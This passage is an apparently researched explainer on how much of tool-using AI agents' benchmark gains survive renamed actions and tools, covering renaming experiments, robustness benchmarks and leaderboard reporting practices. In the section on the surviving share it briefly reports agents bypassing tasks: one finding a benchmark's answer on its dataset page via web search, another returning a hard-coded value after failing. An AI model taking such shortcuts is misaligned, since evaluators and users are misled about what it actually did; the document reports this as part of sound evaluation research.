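|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 21, 96 | 0, 35 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21, 81 | 0, 8 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 40, 66 | 2, 10 | 0.31 |

QwQ-32B kept almost half of its gain, while the model that learned by imitation from the same starting point kept about an eighth. This fits the results for tool-using agents, where imitation also left models more dependent on familiar names than reinforcement learning did. But the two teams used different data, and probably different amounts of it, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

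All three shares are probably too low, because the starting models' scores had little room to fall under the new names. The shares also depend on how the tester prompts the starting model. Qwen2.5-32B answered in about 71 tokens on average. Its chat version, when told to think step by step, solved 38% with ordinary names and still none with the Mystery names. With that version as the starting model, QwQ-32B's share would be 0.60.

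The choice of new names matters even more. Across 15 sets of names, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. If the starting model scored zero under all of them, S would range from 0.07 to 0.63 for the same training and the same puzzles. The hardest names were words that are related in another context, such as "plant" and "harvest" or the stages of a legal case. Unrelated names lowered accuracy less. A tester who picks related words could therefore make a model look much more dependent on the old names than one who picks words at random.

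### Recognising a task in disguise

A model can also do well with meaningless names by working out which familiar problem they conceal. Corrêa and colleagues often saw this in the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google makes visible to users. In the disguised version of Sokoban, the model recognised from the rules alone that something was pushing boxes around a grid. It consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never the other four.

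A model that recognizes a problem can use memorized information about it, so a good score doesn't prove that it reasoned from the definitions alone. But recognition doesn't seem to explain this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 104 tasks to 97 in the four domains it identified, and by a slightly smaller proportion, from 141 to 134, in the four it didn't.

QwQ-32B behaved differently with the only one of its 15 sets of names that consisted of random strings. It explicitly identified the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into the usual actions, and finished in about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that some version of the disguised puzzle was in its training data. The random strings may therefore have been the most familiar names, even though they are meant to be the strictest kind of renaming,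 which is another reason to test with several kinds of name.

Without such a shortcut, a model reasons for longer when the names are new. QwQ-32B used about 3,600 tokens per puzzle with ordinary names and 16,200 with the Mystery ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned at much greater length about random strings, so its score of 231 took more reasoning than its score of 245. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures. An agent that has to respond quickly, or whose operator caps its reasoning to save money, could lose much more performance than these scores suggest.

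### How a model gives a new name its meaning

The length of the reasoning matters because a model seems to learn what the new names mean as it writes. At each of its layers, a language model converts each word into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked QwQ-32B's representations of the four Blocksworld actions as it reasoned under different sets of names.

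Every 200 tokens, they averaged the representations of all recent mentions of an action, such as "attack". They then subtracted the average over all the actions, leaving what distinguished "attack" from the others. Another version of the puzzle might use a different word, such as "illuminate", for picking up a block. If the model was learning what the words meant in the puzzle, the representations of "attack" and "illuminate" should have grown more alike, despite their unrelated meanings in English.

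The model's representations of matching actions became more similar as it reasoned. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model stopped examining single actions and started combining them into plans. The representations also came to resemble those from ordinary Blocksworld.

Kharlapenko and colleagues altered the representations directly to test whether this change helps the model solve puzzles. They took mature representations from puzzles that QwQ-32B had solved and mixed them into an early stage of its reasoning on other puzzles, in a ratio of one part mature to two parts original. This raised accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points for some sets of names. The gain was largest when the mature representations were averaged over many sets of names and so contained little information about any particular word. Subtracting the mature representations lowered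 accuracy by 2.9 points more than a control did.

Even adding random numbers to the early layers helped. The researchers suggest that this noise weakened the word's everyday meaning, which would also explain why words with a coherent story of their own were the hardest to relearn.

These effects are modest, and they come from one model and one puzzle. Some of the control experiments also raised accuracy at later layers, which Kharlapenko and colleagues can't yet explain. When they fed QwQ-32B's reasoning to its base model, the base model's representations changed in much the same way. The base model could already adapt to new names when given long reasoning, but it did not write such reasoning itself. On this account, reasoning training improved performance under new names largely by getting the model to write more reasoning, which let it use an ability it already had.

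If tool-using agents adapt in the same way, an agent that calls a tool after one short thought will have had little chance to adjust to an unfamiliar name. Nobody has yet looked for the same change in an agent's representations of tools, which come with a plain description as well as a name.

### What the reliability study renamed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent handles an airline customer's requests by querying and changing a database. In GAIA, it answers research questions using a web browser, a code interpreter and files. Their measure of robustness to an altered environment, T1/T0 capped at 1, was close to 1 for most models on τ-bench and high on GAIA.

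This result is only weak evidence that agents can handle renaming, because the names barely changed. On τ-bench, the parameter `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, and the fields in the database's replies changed style in the same way. Times changed from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, status labels became upper case, and each reply gained an outer layer of formatting. A wrapper converted the agent's calls back before running them. None of the documented changes replaces a tool's name, and keeping a parameter's words in the same order is about as mild as renaming can be. The code also has a severe setting that shortens `flight_number` to `flt_no`, but the published runs used the medium one.

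On GAIA, the altered environment included an altered question. One example asks for the population of "paris" in lower case, begins with "please", ends with "thank you" and writes the date out in full. Search results and web pages came back in a different format, but the documentation again lists no renamed tools. The high scores show that frontier models cope with changes in formatting, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would perform if `click` were renamed `press`.

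Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice. The τ-bench scores are also coarse, with each task worth almost 4 points, because the study used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had confirmed to be free of errors.

Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments as a hurried user might. Most frontier models handled this well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading rarely matters, whereas an agent researching on the web can search for the wrong thing if it misreads the question.

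A second possibility is that some of the rewordings changed the task. One published example rewords a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands as a question about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Rewording could also accidentally make a question harder. The study describes filters for leftover formatting and very short rewordings, but no check that each version kept the original meaning.

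Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that wording mattered more than appearance for agents that operate a desktop computer. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered GPT-5's average success rate from 57.6% to 56.1%, while instructions that spelled out what counted as success raised it to 68.1%. Because that rewording deliberately added information, the comparison measures how much vague instructions hurt performance, not how sensitive agents are to paraphrases that keep the same meaning.

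### Renamed tools in single calls

*ToolRobustBench* addresses the question more directly because it replaces tool names. Zheng and colleagues gave seven models single-call tasks, such as finding a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, with 16 tools from a simulated set. Average success was 0.979 under normal conditions and 0.918 when the interface changed.

The 0.918 figure combines three changes. New names alone gave 0.930, vaguer descriptions gave 0.927, and making neighbouring tools look more alike must have given about 0.90 if the three count equally. New names lowered the score by around five points, but they varied in severity, from readable alternatives to names resembling the internal codes of a company's software. All three models in the next table had perfect scores under the mild interface changes and got worse as the changes became more severe.

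| Model | No change | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.854 |

One weakness of the headline comparison is that its normal score of 0.979 averages four sets of runs, three of which have nothing to do with tool names. In the interface test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell about four points, from 1.000 under normal conditions to 0.958 under interface changes. It would appear to have improved if the 0.958 were compared with its normal average of 0.927 over all four sets.

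GPT-5.4-mini did worst under interface changes, at 0.856. It solved 21 of a sample of 30 of these tasks, and all 30 when Zheng and colleagues listed a clear alias beside each altered name. It therefore failed at identifying the right tool but could do everything else the tasks required. This doesn't establish that it relied on the old names. An opaque code with a vague description is less informative, so an alias would also help a model with no learned preference for the old names.

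Renaming caused these models less trouble than the other changes did. Average success fell to 0.773 when the user's request was indirect or contradictory, to 0.688 when the tool timed out or returned confusing status messages, and to 0.455 when information in the tool's reply was missing or wrong. Clearer tool output would therefore improve such a model's reliability more than protection against renaming would. But each task involved only one tool, so the results can't reveal a habit that builds up over many calls, as it did in SciWorld.

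### False descriptions and names that don't work

Newer models lost much more in *AgentPerturb*, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two demanding benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has long tasks that span many applications. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

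These averages cover changes to the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation and the tools, so they don't measure the effect of renaming. In each case, Xu and colleagues removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error. The most damaging change on Toolathlon was leaving information out of the user's request, which doesn't involve the interface.

Xu and colleagues' changes to the tools are also faults. In one kind, the prompt lists a tool called `search-code` but the server accepts only `search_code`, whereas in a harmless renaming the new name would work. An agent that copies the name from the prompt will fail, and one that writes the usual form from memory will succeed. A drop on this test could therefore come from an agent that follows its interface perfectly.

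False descriptions test something different. In one example, the description of `read_text_file` wrongly claims that the tool can open only certain types of file. An agent that believes this will look for another way to read the document and may not find one. False descriptions did about four times as much damage as added or missing tools, but this result comes from one model, Hunyuan-3-High, and only about 20 cases of each kind. The groups also contained different tasks, so the exact ratio means little.

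The finding is consistent with agents that read descriptions and act on them. A renamed benchmark is meant to reward this behaviour, which is a problem only when the description is wrong.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change but had succeeded without one. In 27 of them, the agent's output didn't mention that anything might be wrong, and in none did it mention that someone might have altered its input. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a false value and use it in the answer. The agent would therefore probably accept a new tool name without question too, but nobody has tested it on harmless renamings.

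Success rates don't capture all of the damage. Hunyuan-3-High's successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average after a change, although the median barely moved. A few very long attempts caused the increase, and the longest resulted from faulty tool information. Renaming could also increase token use if an agent finds the right call only after many rejected ones, so a test of a frontier model should record token use as well as the score.

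### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies reports the four scores needed to calculate how much of a frontier model's gain from training on tools remains under new names. Rabanser, Zheng, Xu and their colleagues all tested models that had already been trained, so their results can show how fragile a model is but not whether training caused the fragility.

Developers could settle this easily by running the checkpoints from before and after a stage of training on the same tasks, under both the original and the changed names. They already keep these checkpoints, and many of their evaluations run through software that could translate tool names. Outsiders can run the same test on large open models whose developers release the starting version, as the Blocksworld results show on a small scale.

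For closed models, a comparison between harnesses could partly replace the missing checkpoint. Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents. On APEX-Agents, OpenAI's model lost 5.7% and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%, while on Toolathlon they lost 12.6% and 11.6%. With only one harness, we can't tell whether its tools and formats helped or hurt either model. Rabanser and colleagues also used a single harness for each benchmark, and warn that others could give qualitatively different results.

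A tester would have to rename the tools inside each harness to isolate the effect of their names, because harnesses also differ in their prompts, error handling and how much of the earlier conversation they keep. Suppose a model scores 60 in its developer's harness and 50 in an unfamiliar one, and renaming lowers the first score to 51 and the second to 49. The extra loss of eight points in the familiar harness would suggest that the model had learned that harness's tool names, provided that the new names were equally clear in both. If renaming instead lowered both scores by two points, the ten-point advantage would have to come from something else.

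## Judging a leaderboard score

When a trained agent's gain shrinks under new action names but stays above zero, some of the gain depended on the interface, so the reported score overstates how much of the improvement will carry over to another interface. Gu and colleagues also treat the surviving part as better understanding of the tools and the lost part as a shortcut. That may often be roughly right, but the scores alone don't establish it, because other causes can produce the same pattern.

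### Other explanations for a smaller gain

The new names may make the tasks harder for every model, so the tester also compares the base model's scores on both interfaces. In TextCraft, the new names lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by 8.5 points both before fine-tuning (from 42 to 33.5) and after it (from 54 to an average of 45.5). The whole 12-point gain from training therefore survived, and the drop after fine-tuning doesn't show that training made the model rely on the original names. In SciWorld, the base models lost much less than the trained ones, so added difficulty probably explains only a small part of the trained models' drop.

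A gain can also shrink by chance. To rule this out, the tester needs a confidence interval for the size of the drop, calculated from results on the same tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives paired intervals for differences between models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), based on 2,000 resamples. These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so the researchers also trained with a second random seed.

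Many published differences are small enough for variation between repeated evaluations to matter. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), new training data raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 240 multi-turn BFCL tasks from 23.6% to 25.5%, while repeated evaluations of a single model differed by up to 1.6 points. The gain also came entirely from tasks where a needed function was missing, on which accuracy rose by 20 points. Accuracy fell on the other three kinds of task.

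When a gain shrinks after actions are renamed, the agent may still have the skill and fail only because a strict parser rejects the old commands it uses out of habit. Showing the agent the new names while the environment still accepts the old ones tests this explanation. In Sokoban, this restored nearly all of the lost success, so the explanation was correct in that case. Kim and colleagues found something similar with reworded requests.

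Even then, the leaderboard score overstates how well the agent will do on other interfaces. If a shopping site accepts only `press`, an agent that writes `click` can't buy anything, even if it has chosen the right shirt. A small adapter that translates commands may restore the score of an agent with the right skill, while an agent that never learned to shop needs more training.

How much a habit lowers an agent's score also depends on how the benchmark grades attempts. As *PROOF-Gen* explains, BFCL checks the calls in each turn of a conversation against reference calls, while τ²-bench checks the state of the database at the end. An agent that makes a wrong call and then recovers is therefore more likely to get credit on τ²-bench.

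A more lenient scorer can show whether small formatting slips account for the loss. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to judge BFCL's single calls and tells it to ignore capitalization and prefixes such as `api_`. Rescoring saved outputs this way doesn't require running the agent again. The scorer would still reject `click` in place of `press`, so any loss that remains after rescoring has a cause other than formatting slips.

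The scoring program can depend on one format. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), BFCL's multi-turn scorer accepts only Python-style calls, so the researchers could change the notation of the tool descriptions there but not of the agent's calls. If a tester changed the call format without rewriting the scorer, every agent would fail, whatever it had learned.

Specialising in one interface can also be reasonable. A company that trains an agent for its own software wants it to use that software's commands well, so a test through the same interface is the most relevant one. This is true only if the deployed interface matches the one in the test and stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies migrate databases and update tool libraries, and recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals. The company can compare the test's list of tools with its own before deployment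 and rerun some of its own tasks after each update.

The defence is weaker for a public benchmark. Nobody needs an agent to shop in WebShop, and people use WebShop scores to judge how well an agent would do in other shops.

### Why the surviving share is not the share of real ability

The surviving share S describes only the gain from training, not what the model could already do, so an S of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of an agent's ability is real. If a base model scores 60 on both interfaces, and training raises its score to 66 with the original names but leaves it at 60 with the new ones, S is zero even though the agent still solves 60% of the renamed tasks.

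S can also understate what the agent learned, because one failed step can keep the agent from using skills it needs later. Suppose a base model succeeds on 20% of shopping requests under either set of names, and training raises this to 80% with the original names. With the new names, the trained agent gets stuck on an old command in half of its attempts and succeeds on 80% of the others. Its score is 40%, so S is (40 − 20) / (80 − 20), or one third, even though its shopping skill is intact. A clearer error message might raise S without any change to the agent.

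S also depends on which new names the tester chooses. For QwQ-32B, it could range from 0.07 to 0.63 on the same puzzles. S is therefore not a fraction of "real ability", because that would not change with the names.

At the other extreme, an S of 1 means only that the gain did not depend on the names that changed. The agent may still rely on the order of the tools or on a fixed sequence of calls, as some agents trained with reinforcement learning did. It may also have bypassed the task. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests many agents on nine benchmarks. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the benchmark's dataset in a web search and found the answer on its page. In another, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render a file,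 and answered with a hard-coded value. Both shortcuts would work just as well if the tools had different names.

### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Imagine a leaderboard with 500 tasks and two trained agents, A and B. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Base, original names | Trained, original names | Base, new names | Trained, new names | Original gain | Renamed gain | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
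| A | 50 | 70 | 49 | 56 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 59 | 64 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |

A leads by 4 points with the original names, but B leads by 8 with the new ones. Both base models lose only one point, so the new names add little difficulty. A's gain shrinks by 13 points, while B's shrinks by one.

Someone who needs an agent for a different interface should prefer B because it scores higher under the new names, not because its S is higher. A's training still added slightly more than B's on the renamed interface (7 points compared with 5), but B is ahead because it started from a better base model. A researcher choosing a training method might therefore try A's method on B's base model.

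B's lead under the new names is better supported than A's original lead. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired results, the 95% interval is about 4 to 12 points for B's lead and about 0 to 8 points for A's. B's S of 0.83, the share of its gain that it kept, is much less certain because the calculation divides by a gain of only 6 points, so it would make a poor headline result.

Real rankings can change in this way too. PPO, for example, fell behind GRPO when Kim and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's instructions.

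### Questions to ask about an entry

A high score may reflect habits learned from the benchmark's interface if the developer trained the agent on it, whether through the benchmark's own training tasks, recorded runs from its environment, or reinforcement learning inside it. Keeping the test tasks out of the training data doesn't rule this out, because the training and test tasks usually share the same action names. If the developer did not train on the interface, a learned habit is a less likely explanation for the score. It is still possible for a large model whose developer hasn't published its training data, since many benchmarks have been public for years and may be in that data.

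Judging a leaderboard score requires knowing the base model and its score in the same harness, because a score of 70 could reflect a gain of 20 points or of 2. The exact version of the base model also matters. QwQ-32B's surviving share was 0.47 with one version of Qwen2.5-32B as the starting point and 0.60 with another.

If two leaderboard entries used different harnesses to run the agent, the difference between their scores can't be credited to the models alone. On Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, the HAL leaderboard for airline customer service, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high-effort setting scored 56% in one harness and 18% in another, a gap larger than many gains from training. Princeton's *HAL* also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the harness used Anthropic's Claude Code. After also correcting some grading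 errors, the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved.

If a score with renamed actions is available, the reader should check what the tester changed. Replacing `reservation_id` with `reservationId` tests much less than replacing `click` with `press`. That score is also harder to interpret if the tester did not run the base model on the same test.

The reader can check whether a lead is larger than the likely loss by working out how large a loss would reverse the ranking. In the invented example, A leads B by 4 points after gaining 20 from training, so B would catch up if A lost a fifth of its gain and B lost nothing. Losses of that size are common among small agents trained on recorded runs. If A led by 18 points, it would have to lose 90% of its gain for B to catch up. AgentLM lost that much in WebShop, but the newer models that Gu and colleagues trained there did not.

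### When there is no renamed score

Even if an agent hasn't been tested with renamed actions, its leaderboard score shows how well it did on these tasks through this interface. That is enough to compare it with other agents tested in the same way, and it is directly useful to someone who will deploy the agent through the same interface. But if the developer trained the agent on that interface, the score alone doesn't show how much the agent relies on the action names.

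The base model's score isn't a safe minimum for the trained model's score either. In ALFWorld, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 12.5 points below its base model under the new names.

The published results don't support applying a standard discount to every gain, such as assuming that 40% will survive. Qwen3-8B kept 39% of its gain in SciWorld. Applying the same share to that model in WebShop would predict a score of about 43 with renamed actions, but it scored about 83. Assuming a high share can also be wrong. If AgentLM-13B had kept 90% of its WebShop gain, as the newer models did, it would have scored above 50, but it scored less than 5.

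Published shares still help readers decide when a test is worth running. Small models that learned from recordings in a single environment, with the same commands repeated thousands of times, have lost the most. If an agent fits that description, a large loss is plausible, but a reader can't tell from this how large it will be.

If the agent and the benchmark are both public, the reader can run the missing test with a wrapper that renames the benchmark's actions. A buyer can also rename the tools in a copy of its own system and try the agent on tasks that matter to the buyer. This second test doesn't measure how much of the original gain survived, but it shows whether the agent can still do those tasks, which is the more practical question.

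### What the main leaderboards report

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFCL as a standard test of tool calling. BFCL is less exposed to memorised names than WebShop is. Its single-turn prompts use many different functions, so a model gains little from practising any one name. The multi-turn part is probably more exposed, because its conversations run on a set of simulated services. According to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, the current version also tests format sensitivity, but the result doesn't count towards the overall score. Changing formats is also different from changing names, and Lv and colleagues' agents handled one much better than the other.

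For τ²-bench, the usual measures are the success rate and pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Entries are difficult to compare because, according to Steel.dev's *τ-bench*, a page that tracks published results, submissions differ in their prompts, tool descriptions and number of attempts, and some scores come from the developers themselves. Entries may therefore already use different interfaces, but without a controlled comparison nobody can tell how much this affects the ranking. Readers also need to check the version because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers renamed the current framework τ³-bench in March 2026.

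HAL's airline leaderboard gives readers much of the information they need. In March 2026 it listed each entry's harness, model, accuracy, cost and number of runs, and showed which results the Princeton team had reproduced. It did not include scores on tasks with renamed actions. Each entry came from a single run on 50 tasks, so the top score of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and 12 of the other 25 entries fall within it. In December 2025, the team removed all the results from one harness because its worked examples contained tasks from the test set. Renaming the actions would not have revealed that problem, since the examples would have helped under any names.

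By then, the team had stopped adding new models to HAL so it could concentrate on reliability. Its separate dashboard, Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, has a column showing the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when tool interfaces change. In March 2026, nine of the 13 agents had the maximum of 1.00, and the lowest had 0.72. These figures are based on only 26 tasks. The agent with 0.72 had an accuracy of 32.1%, so it lost about two tasks. The interface changes were also mild, and the column compares each agent with itself, not with its base model.

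The public leaderboard that Zhou and colleagues run for AgentRobustBench comes closest to providing the four scores. Contributors upload their models' answers, and the site scores them all with the same program. It reports robustness separately for each group of changes and includes entries for several base models, so readers can calculate how much of a gain remains under each group.

LoopTool-32B had the highest accuracy of the 21 models on unchanged tasks, at 77.9%, compared with 75.4% for Qwen3-32B, its counterpart without the extra training for tool use. Averaged over all the changes, LoopTool-32B scored 50.8% and Qwen3-32B 52.4%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the results show no clear benefit from the extra training, even on the unchanged tasks where LoopTool-32B ranked first.

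AgentRobustBench still can't replace a renaming test. Its changes include typos, duplicate tools, misleading costs and failed calls, but none simply gives every tool a neutral new name. It also has only 199 unchanged tasks, so it can't measure small gains, such as the 3 points that ToolRL added to Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

Better error reporting is practical. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, lists each score with a margin of error, such as 73.9% ± 1.3%, and the cost of the run. It also marks results that its own team has produced and verified.

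### Scores that have to hold every time

An average score can also hide how consistently an agent gives the right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The models answered each question six times, without tools.

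The top five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. For the top five models, that probability averaged 85.8%.

The variants were about as hard as the original questions, so this drop isn't evidence that rewording confuses the models. Most of it would happen anyway, because the models have more chances to fail. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the top five models' average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. If the four questions in a family had been unrelated, requiring four correct answers to each would have given about 83%, slightly less than the actual figure. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one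 model in a test panel had got wrong.

The same arithmetic can mislead someone reading scores from a renamed benchmark. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, whatever the actions are called. Its chance of solving a task under each of three different sets of names is 0.9³, or 73%. Comparing this with its ordinary score of 90% would suggest that renaming caused a 17-point loss, although the names have no effect. The right comparison is with its chance of solving the task in each of three runs under the original names, which is also 73%.

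The stricter score is still the one that matters when every failure is serious. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. A leaderboard should therefore report both the average and the consistent success rate under the original and the new action names.

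### A minimum reporting standard

A developer who trains an agent on a benchmark's interface and then reports a score on that benchmark should provide at least the information in this table. The right-hand column is an invented entry for Agent A.

| What to report | Entry for Agent A |
|---|---|
| Training that used this benchmark or its interface | Imitation of 2,000 recorded runs with the original action names |
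| Harness, its version and how it treats old names | Version 1.2 of the public harness, which rejects old names and gives the new ones in an error message |
| Base model's score in the same harness | 50 |
| Trained agent's score | 70 |
| Scores with synonyms | Base 49, trained 58 |
| Scores with symbols | Base 49, trained 54 |
| Lost gain, with a 95% interval | 13 points (4 to 22) |
| Number of tasks and runs | 500 tasks, one run under each set of names |
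| Interface changes used in training | None |

Readers can calculate S from the scores. Publishing each task's result as well would let them calculate a narrower, paired interval and see whether the agent still solves the same tasks.

Developers who can't or won't release the base model's scores can still publish the trained agent's scores under all three sets of names. Those scores show how much performance a user might lose, but not how much of the gain survived.

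Leaderboard organisers should choose the new names, keep some private and include at least one held-out perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues recommend building benchmarks so that testers can rename fields and reorder responses automatically, which would make new versions easier to produce.

Testing two models under three sets of names takes six runs instead of one. On HAL, one run of the 50 airline tasks cost $11.36 with o4-mini and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, so six runs would cost about $70 or $1,080. Larger benchmarks and repeated runs would cost more. Organisers who can't afford this for every entry could start with the top few, where a point or two can decide the ranking and developers have the most to gain from training on the benchmark.
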